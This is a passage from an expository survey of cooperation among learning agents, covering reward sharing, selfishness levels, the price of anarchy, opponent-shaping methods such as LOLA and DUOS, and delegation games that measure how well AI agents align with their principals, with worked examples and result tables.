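In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents did well without sharing rewards, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches. Whoever picks an apple gets all of it, while the whole group bears the loss from slower regrowth, so each agent's part of that loss shrinks as the group grows. Agents that had previously trained only alone learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more of their own reward than the estimated level, though they took longer.

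Sharing rewards did not help in Externality Mushrooms. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent gains in the long run from eating the kind that rewards everyone. Total reward was highest when one agent behaved less cooperatively than the rest, so this world was not a social dilemma by the researchers' definition, although it looks like one.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested equal sharing in nine simulated worlds, five of which appear below. It varied the weight each agent placed on every other agent's reward, relative to its own, from 0 (no sharing) to 1 (a common reward). On this scale, the threshold in the donation game is 1/3.

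| World | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest (open) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Coop Mining, where agents can dig iron alone or gold together, a small weight on others' rewards is enough for stable cooperation. In Gift Refinement, where tokens become more valuable when an agent gives them away, any weight below 1 leaves the group far short of its best result. The group's results often improve gradually as the weight increases, with no sharp threshold. In Clean Up, agents earned more on average with a weight of 1/2 than with a common reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents with a common reward find it hard to tell which of their own actions helped, and can benefit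 from others' work without contributing.

The two sets of experiments agree fairly well on Clean Up but not on Commons Harvest. In Commons Harvest, a weight of 0.4 was enough in Willis and colleagues' experiments, but 0.5 achieved only two thirds of the best result in Guo and colleagues' version. The layouts and training methods differed, so a measured level applies to a particular combination of game and training method.

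### The selfishness level and the price of anarchy

An older measure adds concern for the group on top of a player's own payoff. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, give each player

own payoff + α × (total payoff of all players)

The selfishness level is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest total payoff is a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises. In the donation game, giving changes the giver's payoff, including the α term, by −1 + 2α, so the level is 1/2. A player with α = 1/2 counts its own payoff 1.5 times and the other's 0.5 times, the same three-to-one ratio as before.

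The two measures differ when a game has several equilibria. In a stag hunt, both players hunting the stag is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0. The self-interest level is 2/3 in the version Willis and colleagues use, because it requires that hunting the stag be a player's best choice even if the other player hunts a hare. Meeting this condition protects cooperation against a partner's mistakes or doubts, but players must share more of their rewards.

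The selfishness level can rise or fall as a group grows. If a gift costs 1 and brings 3 to every other player, the level falls from 1/2 with two players to 1/26 with ten, because each gift benefits more players. In a public goods game where a fund doubles all contributions and divides the result equally, the level rises from 0.5 with four players to 0.98 with a hundred. The total benefit of a contribution stays the same, but the contributor gets back less of it.

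Players can come close to the best total even when the level is infinite. Suppose two players each take a fraction of a common resource, and each gets its own fraction times whatever fraction is left. The total is highest, at 0.25, when they take half between them. If each is taking a quarter and one takes 0.01 more, that player gains 0.0024 and the total falls by only 0.0001. The ratio of the gain to the loss grows without limit as the extra amount shrinks, so no finite α makes the best outcome exactly stable. Yet selfish players reach 89% of the best total, and players with α = 1 reach 98%.

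The price of anarchy measures how much the players lose rather than how much concern for each other they need. It is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. In the donation game, the total at the worst equilibrium is 0, so the price of anarchy has no finite value. Adding 1 to every payoff makes it 6/2 = 3, and adding 100 makes it 1.02. Neither change affects the players' incentives, and the selfishness level stays at 1/2.

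Apt and Schäfer proved that the size of the loss from selfish play does not determine how much concern for others is needed to prevent it. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 1, while a lone defector gets 4/3 and its partner 0. The selfishness level, which measures the concern needed, is 1/2 whether mutual defection earns each player 0.5 or 0.01, because it depends only on the temptation to leave the best outcome. The price of anarchy, which measures the loss, is 2 in the first case and 100 in the second.

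### When concern for others does not help

Concern for the group can keep players in a bad equilibrium. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) gives an example where players choose between two facilities and the users of each facility split its cost. Suppose there are ten players, one facility costs 1, the other costs 20, and all ten are using the expensive one. A selfish player would leave, paying 1 instead of 2. Now suppose each player puts half its weight on its own cost and half on the group's total. Leaving saves the player 1, but it adds 1 to the total, because the others still pay for the expensive facility. The player has no reason to move, and the group pays 20 instead of 1.

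Selfish players can get stuck in the same way only if the second facility costs no more than 10. The table shows the price of anarchy for several kinds of games as the weight α on the group's total rises from 0 to 1. In games with costs, the price of anarchy is the cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost.

| Game | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the cost of facilities, 10 players | 10 | 20 | No limit |
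| Choosing routes, with delays proportional to traffic or rising in a straight line | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Building infrastructure with overlapping benefits | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Choosing one road each from the same set | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

These figures describe the worst game of each kind, so they don't mean that concern usually does harm. In the first two rows, Chen and colleagues' upper bound on the price of stability falls to 1 as α rises to 1. Concern makes good outcomes easier to sustain, but it can also stop a player from being the first to leave a bad one. The size of each player's effect also matters. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) cites a result that the price of anarchy falls as altruism rises in traffic with infinitely many drivers, each with a negligible effect.

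When players put different weights on others' rewards, there may be no stable set of choices. In *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008), Hoefer and Skopalik show that when pure altruists and pure egoists choose among the same roads, there may be no equilibrium unless they randomise.

Sharing rewards does not help when players' interests are completely opposed or identical. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who keeps a share s of its payoff u and receives a share 1 − s of its opponent's payoff −u gets su − (1 − s)u = (2s − 1)u. For s between 1/2 and 1, this is the original game with smaller stakes. If the players already have identical payoffs, sharing leaves those payoffs unchanged, so it cannot move a group out of a poor equilibrium. *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) therefore concentrates on mixed-motive games,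 where agents can learn how much to share.

One example is a road network that shows Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone slower. Four drivers can each take either of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers on it. With two drivers on each route, every journey takes 65 minutes. When a new link lets drivers use both narrow roads, all four selfish drivers do so, and every journey takes 80 minutes.

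Suppose each driver counts a minute of another driver's time as w minutes of their own. If w is above 1/6, the 80-minute outcome is no longer stable, because a driver who returns to a wide road loses 5 minutes and saves each of the other three 10. Two of the four drivers then stop using the link, and the average journey falls to 67.5 minutes. It returns to 65 minutes only if w reaches 3/4. The selfishness level reflects only the 3/4 threshold, although passing 1/6 already recovers 12.5 of the 15 minutes lost.

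Equal sharing also leaves open who should do what. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. If each player keeps 3/5 of their own reward and splits the rest equally among the others, there are three equally good equilibria, one for each possible defector, and the players may fail to agree on one. They can instead choose the defector in advance and arrange unequal transfers that make each player's assigned action their best choice, but then each can keep only 3/11 of their own reward.

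### From threshold to behaviour

Near a sharp threshold, a tiny change in rewards can end cooperation. In the donation game, giving is better by 0.04 when each player keeps 0.74 of its payoff and worse by 0.04 when each keeps 0.76. Between these two cases, the total payoff at equilibrium falls from 4 to 0. A player who withheld in the first case would lose only 0.04 of its own mixed reward, so the prediction assumes that agents notice very small differences. It also assumes that they can only give or withhold. If they can vary how much they contribute, as in the commons example, cooperation may decline gradually.

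The threshold also assumes that the players meet only once. Suppose instead that two wholly selfish players repeat the donation game, discounting each successive round by a factor γ, which can also stand for the probability of another round. Each player gives until the other withholds, then withholds forever.

A player who always gives receives 2 + 2γ + 2γ² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − γ). One who withholds in the first round gets 3 and then nothing. Giving is at least as good when

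2/(1 − γ) ≥ 3

which means that γ is at least 1/3. For a general cost and benefit, γ must be at least c/b. The threat to withhold for ever is credible, because withholding is the best response to a player who always withholds. Two agents that place no weight on each other's reward can therefore cooperate indefinitely if they expect to keep meeting.

Patience can also make up for a lack of sharing. If each player keeps a share s of its own reward, a player who withholds from a giver earns 4s − 1 once, so cooperation is stable only if γ is at least (4s − 3)/(4s − 1), for any s from 3/4 to 1.

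| Share kept | Lowest discount that sustains giving |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0 |

Repetition doesn't help if both players know which round is the last. They withhold in that round because their choice can't affect any later ones. Nothing they do in the round before can then change the last one, so they withhold there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Willis and colleagues conclude that a fixed number of rounds leaves the self-interest level unchanged. People still often cooperate in such games while the end is far off. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes one explanation, which is that a rational player may act like a habitual cooperator if the other player isn't sure which kind it is facing.

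Punishment also requires each player to notice when the other has withheld, which is hard if the effects are delayed or have several possible causes. A long future makes cooperation possible for selfish players but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual withholding remains an equilibrium however patient they are, since neither gains by giving to someone who will never give back.

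## How learning agents with different rewards come to cooperate or fail to

Agents that learn by trial and error change their behavior in many small steps, without comparing equilibria and picking the better one. As a result, they often end up in mutual withholding even when the game has a cooperative equilibrium.

### Conflicting gradients

Many learning agents follow a gradient, the direction in which a small change to their policy raises expected reward fastest. Suppose the players of the one-shot donation game give with probabilities p and q. The first expects 3q − p and the second 3p − q, so the expected total is 2p + 2q. The gradient of the first player's payoff with respect to p is −1, while the gradient of the total is +2.

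*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) treats the individual and collective gradients as conflicting when their product is negative. For a policy with many parameters, this product is the sum of the products of matching entries. In this game the product is −2 for every p and q, so each learner gives less and less until it stops giving. If each player keeps a share s of its own payoff, its gradient becomes 3 − 4s, and the conflict disappears when s is below the self-interest level of 3/4.

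In the repeated game, the direction of an agent's gradient depends on how its partner responds to gifts. Suppose the partner gives with probability u after receiving a gift and v after not receiving one. Giving lowers the agent's reward by 1 and raises its chance of getting 3 in the next round by u − v, so it changes the agent's discounted return by −1 + 3γ(u − v). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, giving increases the return only if u − v is above 0.37. If u and v start at random values between 0 and 1, they meet this condition only about 20% of the time. Once the partner always withholds, u − v is zero and the agent has no reason to start giving again.

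In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Jakob Foerster and colleagues tested "naive" learners, which treat the other agent's policy as fixed, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The learners learned to defect regardless of what had happened in the previous round.

### Following the collective gradient

One remedy is to make the agents move in a different direction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, propose Altruistic Gradient Adjustment (AgA). They work with losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so the agents move against this gradient:

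ξ_c + λ(ξ + H_c ξ_c)

Here ξ lists the gradients of the agents' own losses, ξ_c lists the gradients of the collective loss, and H_c contains the second derivatives of the collective loss. The number λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Moving against H_c ξ_c leads towards points where the collective gradient is zero. Such a point may be the worst outcome as well as the best, so λ takes the sign of

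(ξ_c · H_c ξ_c)(ξ · H_c ξ_c + ‖H_c ξ_c‖²)

Li and colleagues proved that, near such a point, this choice turns the agents towards the point if it is stable and away from it if it is unstable.

In the one-shot donation game, the collective loss is linear in p and q, so H_c is zero. Each player's own loss has a gradient of 1 and the collective loss has a gradient of −2, which makes the adjusted gradient −2 + λ. The players learn to give whenever λ is below 2, but only because of the collective gradient; their own gradients slow this learning.

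Li and colleagues tested the method on a game in which two players each contribute up to 1 to a fund. The fund grows by half and is split equally. The total payoff is 2 if neither contributes and 3 if both contribute everything. They also tested it with groups of five agents in versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest, the apple-picking worlds used to estimate self-interest levels. Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same.

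| Gradient followed | Public goods, total | Clean Up, total | Clean Up, equality | Harvest, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own | 2.32 | 24.9 | 0.97 | 623 |
| Collective | 2.81 | 72.0 | 0.88 | 626 |
| AgA | 2.90 | 83.9 | 0.95 | 683 |

In the public goods game and Clean Up, the collective gradient alone accounted for more than three quarters of the improvement. AgA made a larger difference in Harvest. However, the Clean Up and Harvest figures are the highest totals reached during training, with only three runs per method. The best λ was 100 in one world and 0.1 in the other, so someone using AgA in a new world would have to search for a good value.

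AgA also requires the agents to share information about their rewards during training, and a selfish agent would not choose to follow it. If one player of the donation game follows the adjusted gradient and gives, the other gets 3 by following its own gradient and 2 by following the adjusted one. The method therefore suits a designer who trains all the agents, but not rivals who each train their own.

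### Anticipating how the other agent learns

A selfish agent can still learn to cooperate if it takes into account that its behaviour affects what the other agent learns. Foerster and colleagues' method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), was an early example. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains that a LOLA agent optimises the result it will get after the other agent's next learning step, instead of the result it gets now. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) writes the change in the first agent's parameters θ₁ as

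δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected returns, ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, and δ and η set the step sizes. The first term is the naive update. The second term multiplies the effect of the other agent's policy on V₁ by the effect of θ₁ on what the other agent learns.

The second term is zero in the one-shot donation game, because the other player's gradient is −1 whatever the first player does. Repetition changes this. Suppose the second player gives with probability x in every round, and the first gives with probability r after receiving a gift and never otherwise. In a long game, their average payoffs per round are

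V₁ = 3x − rx

V₂ = 3rx − x

A naive first player would lower r, because its gradient is −x. But the second player's gradient is 3r − 1, so it learns to give more if r is above 1/3. LOLA adds 3η(3 − r) to the first player's gradient. With r = 0.2, x = 0.5 and η = 0.1, this changes the gradient from −0.5 to +0.34, so the first player starts to return more gifts.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating if the other agent cooperated in the previous round and defecting if it defected.

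The same reasoning can lead to exploitation. If the first player in the example returns only 40% of gifts, a naive second player still learns to give every time. The first player then averages 2.6 per round and the second 0.2, whereas each would get 2 if both always gave.

LOLA has other weaknesses. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which applies the idea to language-model agents, points out that LOLA needs access to the other agent's learning rule, relies on noisy estimates of second derivatives and looks only one step ahead. *COLA* (2022) adds that LOLA's basic form assumes a naive opponent. This assumption is wrong when two LOLA agents meet, because each tries to influence the other without allowing for the other's influence on it.

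Later methods make fewer assumptions. Duque and colleagues (2025) proposed Advantage Alignment, which works with advantages. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which for two agents amounts to

own advantage now + βγ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (other's advantage now)

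The agent values the other's gains if its own past actions have turned out better than average, and the other's losses if those actions have turned out worse. In the one-shot donation game, a player gives if it puts a weight of more than 1/3 on the other's payoff. Reward sharing fixes this weight in advance, whereas here it depends on how the agent's past actions have turned out.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got selfish agents to cooperate without a special update rule. Their agents played 100 rounds of a donation game in which giving lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agents remembered the whole game so far, but nobody told them what kind of opponent they faced. These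 agents learned to cooperate with each other, while agents that trained only against another learner, or that were told who their opponent was, ended up defecting.

Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps, each of which they tested separately. First, training against many strategies teaches an agent to work out how its opponent plays and adapt during the game. Second, this makes the agent exploitable, because an opponent can reward it just enough to keep it cooperating. New agents trained against an adaptive agent of this kind averaged about 0.9 or 1.25 per round, depending on the learning method, when mutual cooperation would have earned each player 1. Third, when two exploiters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

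Some pairs of exploiters trained with one of the two learning methods later returned to mutual defection. The games had a fixed length, so fully rational players would have defected throughout. The small networks in the experiment behaved as if the game had no end, but more capable agents might not.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a neural network learn the update rule itself. The rule, DUOS, uses only an agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. After each match, it adjusts how likely the agent is to cooperate following each possible outcome of a round. They trained DUOS to maximise an agent's average payoff over 100 matches against naive learners, copies of itself, and players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. They later added opponents trained to exploit it.

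In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, DUOS's behavior depended heavily on its partner. After 50 matches against DUOS, a naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. The learner had therefore been drawn into cooperating by how DUOS's policy changed from match to match, not just by the final policy. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds overall and in 99.8% by the end.

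The cooperation between copies is weaker evidence about selfish learning than it seems, because when copies played each other in training, Lee and colleagues gave both the average of their two payoffs. This turned the interaction into a common-payoff game. The agents had a selfish objective only against other opponents, and they learned to exploit the naive ones.

In a tournament against other learning methods, DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma despite earning less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. For the other two games, a stag hunt and chicken, the researchers used the rule that DUOS had learned on the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, DUOS beat every opponent but came only fifth. A player can win a pairing in that game only by hunting a hare while the other hunts the stag, which earns 3 instead of the 4 each would get from hunting the stag together. In chicken, DUOS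 and two other methods that had learned to exploit opponents often refused to yield to each other, which is the worst outcome for both players.

### Help that the other agent cannot see

Agents can fail to learn cooperation even when their gradients don't conflict. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, placed two agents in a small grid with a locked door for each agent but only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent earns another 1 if both open their doors. An agent that has used the key loses nothing by dropping it for the other, and may gain the extra reward. But an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other has left it there.

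All nine learning methods tested opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open made no difference, but telling them their own last action helped the simplest method, a plain policy gradient, probably because the agents could then connect the later reward with having dropped the key. More elaborate methods designed for teams still failed.

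Success still varied a lot with the plain policy gradient. Malenfant and Richards reduced the variation with a correction term inspired by LOLA that uses only the agent's own policy. LOLA had a similar typical success rate but was less stable. Their correction requires the agent to know which part of its reward is shared.

### Not knowing how far rewards agree

An agent may also be unsure whether cooperation is in its interest. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, using a public goods game. Two players have 4 coins each and contribute all or none of them. The contributions are multiplied by a factor f and split equally, so contributing changes a player's own payoff by 2f − 4 and the other's by 2f. When f is 1.5, these changes are −1 and +3, and the game is the donation game with 4 added to every payoff.

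Ten agents learned by playing in random pairs, with f anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5. In one version they saw f exactly, and in the other each agent saw it with a random error whose standard deviation was 2. A selfish agent should contribute if it expects f to be above 2. Because the possible values are spread evenly around 2, an agent with a noisy reading should contribute when that reading is above 2. The fifth column shows how often such an agent would contribute.

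| f | Effect on own payoff, other's | Contributed, f known | Contributed, f uncertain | Best selfish use of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3, +1 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | −2, +2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | −1, +3 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 3.5 | +3, +7 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

The clearest loss is at f = 3.5, where contributing is best for both the contributor and its partner. Uncertainty reduced contributions from 98% to 40%, which cut the average payoff from 13.8 to 8. Some of the drop in contributions was unavoidable, since even the best use of the readings would have kept them at only 77%. The rest came from the agents learning to be too cautious.

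The fall at f = 1.5 is harder to interpret because selfish agents that knew f should not have contributed there. Simpler learners, which stored a separate value for each f, did not contribute. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the neural networks contributed partly because they had trained on many games in which contributing increased their own reward.

They also tried two ways to restore cooperation under uncertainty. In the first, 90% of an agent's reward was what it would have earned against a copy of itself. This raised contributions to 78% at f = 3.5 and 45% at f = 1.5, but also to 31% at f = 0.5, where a contributor loses 3 and the other player gains only 1. In the second, agents earned a good reputation by contributing when their partner had a good reputation and withholding when their partner had a bad one. Contributions rose to 65% at f = 3.5 and 33% at f = 1.5. Adding agents that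 always followed this norm raised contributions further, but it also did so in games where contributing did more harm than good.

### Choosing when to work together

Agents may also share some goals but not others. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, give the example of sharing a journey with a friend, which makes sense only if both are going the same way. In their model, some goals need two agents and are worth more than goals an agent can achieve alone. A goal is worth pursuing if it rewards the agent and either a teammate shares it or the agent can achieve it alone. The agent's goals may overlap with its teammate's fully, partly or not at all, and it sees only a noisy signal of what the teammate wants.

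An agent can collaborate too much, by pursuing a joint goal that its teammate doesn't share, or too little, by settling for a lesser goal when the teammate would have helped with a better one. Taylor-Davies and colleagues used two tasks to measure these errors:

- In cooperative reaching, each corner of a grid is worth 1 or 0 to each agent, but only if both go there. The centre is worth 0.2 to an agent that goes alone. An agent can't leave once it has chosen.
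- In level-based foraging, agents collect three kinds of fruit and differ in which kinds reward them. One agent can collect small fruit, but larger fruit needs both.

In the reaching task, a corner that rewards the agent is worth trying if the teammate has more than a 1 in 5 chance of coming. An unsure agent therefore loses less by collaborating too much than by collaborating too little.

The GRILL method separates learning how to achieve a goal from learning which goal to choose. For example, picking an apple takes the same steps for every agent, but whether to pick it depends on what the agent and its teammate want. GRILL first sorts recordings of other agents' behaviour into types of goal, without using labels, and learns to imitate each type. Reinforcement learning then only has to choose the goal.

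They compared GRILL with PPO, a general reinforcement learning method, and with LIAM and OMG, which build a model of the teammate. GRILL earned the highest average reward in both tasks at every level of overlap. In the reaching task, all the methods did nearly as well as a program given everyone's goals when those goals overlapped at least partly. When the goals didn't overlap, agents trained with any of the methods went to corners too often, and PPO agents chose the centre less than 30% of the time.

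The gap was wider in foraging, where agents using the other methods tried to collect fruit that earned them nothing. Over 90% of the GRILL agents' choices were worth pursuing, but this figure counts small fruit that an agent could collect alone, even when a teammate would have helped with something better. GRILL agents missed these chances to collaborate slightly more often than the other agents did.

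A version called GRILL-M also learns to predict the teammate's actions, which helps most when the teammate's goals are hard to observe directly. In foraging, it earned 5.5% more than GRILL when the signal of those goals was fairly clear, 95% more when the signal was very noisy, and 143% more when there was no signal.

### Agents that choose their own goals

In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2023), agents choose their own goals, so their reward functions change from one episode to the next. Two agents share a room with six landmarks. Each of the 6 individual goals is met when either agent reaches a particular landmark, while each of the 15 cooperative goals requires the agents to reach two landmarks between them. Cooperative goals are worth twice as much. If the agents choose at random, they pick the same cooperative goal only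 3.4% of the time (15 of 441 cases), so they rarely get to practise one together.

The researchers varied how often both agents had the same goal in training, then tested the agents on shared goals. They also measured specialisation, how often an agent went to its usual landmark when a goal had two landmarks.

| Goals in training | Reward in tests | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen separately | 0.828 | 0.72 |
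| Made the same in half of episodes | 0.913 | 0.81 |
| Always the same | 0.917 | 0.92 |

Agents that shared a goal in half of the episodes did almost as well as agents that shared one in all of them. In a smaller room with three landmarks, agents that chose their goals separately eventually did just as well as those that shared one. Agreement therefore matters most when there are many possible goals.

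Letting the agents see each other's goals hardly helped. They learned to recognise when their goals were incompatible, but this didn't give them any more practice on shared goals.

Agents with the same goal can also fail to cooperate, because two agents that want the same pair of landmarks may still go to the same one. Neither could easily tell where the other was heading, so they did best by forming fixed habits about who went where. Agents whose goals matched more often in training formed stronger habits.

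Nisioti and colleagues also found a way for agents to agree on goals without anyone assigning them. Before each episode, one agent, picked at random, chooses a goal and sends a message, and the other chooses its own goal after receiving it. The messages have no meaning at first. Each agent keeps a record of the reward it has earned with each combination of goal and message, and bases its later choices on that record. These agents scored 0.914, about the same as agents that always had the same goal, although they received no reward for agreeing.

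The agents didn't always choose the same goal. When cooperative goals were worth four times as much as individual ones, an agent that learned its partner was heading for one landmark sometimes chose a cooperative goal that included that landmark. The agent then only had to reach the other landmark, and both agents could succeed with different goals.

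## Delegation: people represented by AI agents that meet each other

When several people each send an AI agent to act for them, problems of control and cooperation can arise together. Sourbut and colleagues call this setting a delegation game. Each person, or principal, has one agent, and only the agents act. One payoff table gives the value of each outcome to the agents, and a second gives its value to the principals.

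In the paper's example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway (A) and a coast road (B). Each car values A at 6 and B at 2. If both choose the same route, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on A or 2 on B. The passengers have their own payoffs, and the first passenger would rather see the coast.

| Routes of first and second car | Cars' payoffs | Cars' average | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' average |
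|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

Each car does better on A whatever the other does, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other is on A and 6 instead of 0 if the other is on B. Both therefore take A and get 3, although they would average 4 by splitting up. The passengers average 2.5, half of what they could have had.

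Better cooperation between the cars might not fix this. The cars average 4 whichever one takes the coast road, but the passengers average 5 if the first car takes it and only 3 if the second does.

### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment and capability separately, for each agent and for the group. Alignment depends only on the payoffs, while capability depends on how the agents play, so any combination of scores is possible.

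To compare payoffs u in different units, they subtract a central value c and divide by the size of what remains:

v = (u − c) / ‖u − c‖

In the car example, c is the midpoint between a player's highest and lowest payoffs, and the size ‖·‖ of a list is its largest absolute value. An agent's individual alignment (IA) with its principal is then

IA = 1 − ½ ‖v of principal − v of agent‖

which is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.

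| Routes | First car | First passenger | Second car | Second passenger | Average of cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B, A | −1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| B, B | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first car's reward differs most from its passenger's when only that car takes the coast road. The difference there is 4/3, so the car's alignment is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The second car's reward never differs from its passenger's by more than 1/3, so its alignment is 5/6.

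Using the largest difference keeps the arithmetic simple, but it can give a score of 0 to preferences that are not exact opposites. Sourbut and colleagues instead use the average payoff as c and the L₂ size in their experiments. Individual alignment is then one minus the Pearson distance that EPIC uses, and the two cars score 0.24 and 0.90.

Collective alignment (CA) compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's welfare. If sᵢ is the size of agent i's payoffs after centring, this imaginary agent's payoffs μ are the sum of all the centred payoffs divided by the sum of the sizes. Then

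CA = 1 − Σ (sᵢ / Σ s) ‖μ − vᵢ‖

Both cars have size 3, so μ is the average in the last column of the table. Each car differs from it by at most 2/3, which gives a collective alignment of 1/3.

An agent's individual capability (IC) is how well it does for itself, given what the others do:

IC = (its payoff − lowest it could have got) / (highest it could have got − lowest it could have got)

Kosoy's measure of alignment uses the same fraction, but for the other player's payoff. A car that takes A scores 1, and one that takes A with probability 0.7 scores 0.7.

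Collective capability (CC) is how far the agents overcome their selfish incentives. Let w⋆ be the agents' highest possible average payoff and w₀ their average at the worst Nash equilibrium. Let w_ε be their average at the worst outcome that fits their individual capabilities. The agents have collective capability CC if they are sure of an average of at least

w_ε + CC · (w⋆ − w₀)

For cars that make no mistakes, w_ε and w₀ are both 3 and w⋆ is 4. The cars score 0 if they both take A, 0.5 if they secure an average of 3.5, and 1 if they always split up. The idea comes from the price of anarchy, which also uses the worst equilibrium. The agents can cooperate through messages, promises, norms or anything else.

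Sourbut and colleagues accept the objection that no amount of skill should make a player cooperate in a true prisoner's dilemma, but reply that agents with better cooperative abilities would not have ended up in one. Their measure therefore shows how much the agents cooperated, but not how they managed it or whether they will do so again.

### The welfare bound

The main theorem limits the regret in the principals' average payoff:

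regret ≤ (4K/n) Σ Sᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r(w₀ − w_ε) + r(1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀) + R

Here n is the number of principals and Sᵢ is the size of principal i's centred payoffs, so misalignment matters more for a principal with more at stake. The constant K depends on how one measures size, and is 1 in the car example. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals'. It lies between the smallest and largest of the ratios Sᵢ/sᵢ, which are 1/3 and 1 for the two pairs here. The table uses r = 2/3.

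| Term | Source of loss | Value when both cars take A |
|---|---|---|
| (4K/n) Σ Sᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) | Agents want different things from their principals | 2.33 |
| r(w₀ − w_ε) | Agents make individual mistakes | 0 |
| r(1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀) | Agents fail to cooperate | 0.67 |
| R | Agents' payoffs weigh the principals unequally | 0.67 |

The terms add up to 3.67. The passengers' actual regret is 2.5, and the largest possible regret in this game is 3.5, so the bound doesn't rule out any outcome here. The bound is more useful as a list of everything that has to go right. If all four terms are zero, the principals get the best possible result.

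Collective alignment (CA) also limits how far the best achievable average payoff can fall below the ideal, which is the average of the agents' individual best payoffs. The gap is at most (K/n) Σ sᵢ · (1 − CA). For the cars, this limit is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals the actual gap between the ideal of 6 and the achievable 4.

### When high scores are not enough

Faithful agents withhold from each other in the donation game, and Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss from this kind of failure can be almost total. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma gets 0.99 if both cooperate and 0.01 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and its partner 0. Mutual defection then loses 98% of the range between the worst and the ideal welfare. More extreme payoffs can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

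Near-perfect agreement between the agents does not prevent this either. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number, from 2 to 100 in one common version. If they name the same number, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other player receives the lower number minus 2.

The players' payoffs never differ by more than 4, on a scale from 0 to 101, and their collective alignment is 0.96 if size is again measured by the largest absolute value. Yet if both name 100, either can get 101 by naming 99 instead. Either player can likewise gain by undercutting any other shared number above 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2, even though they could have had 100 each. As the range of numbers grows, collective alignment and the share of welfare lost both approach 1.

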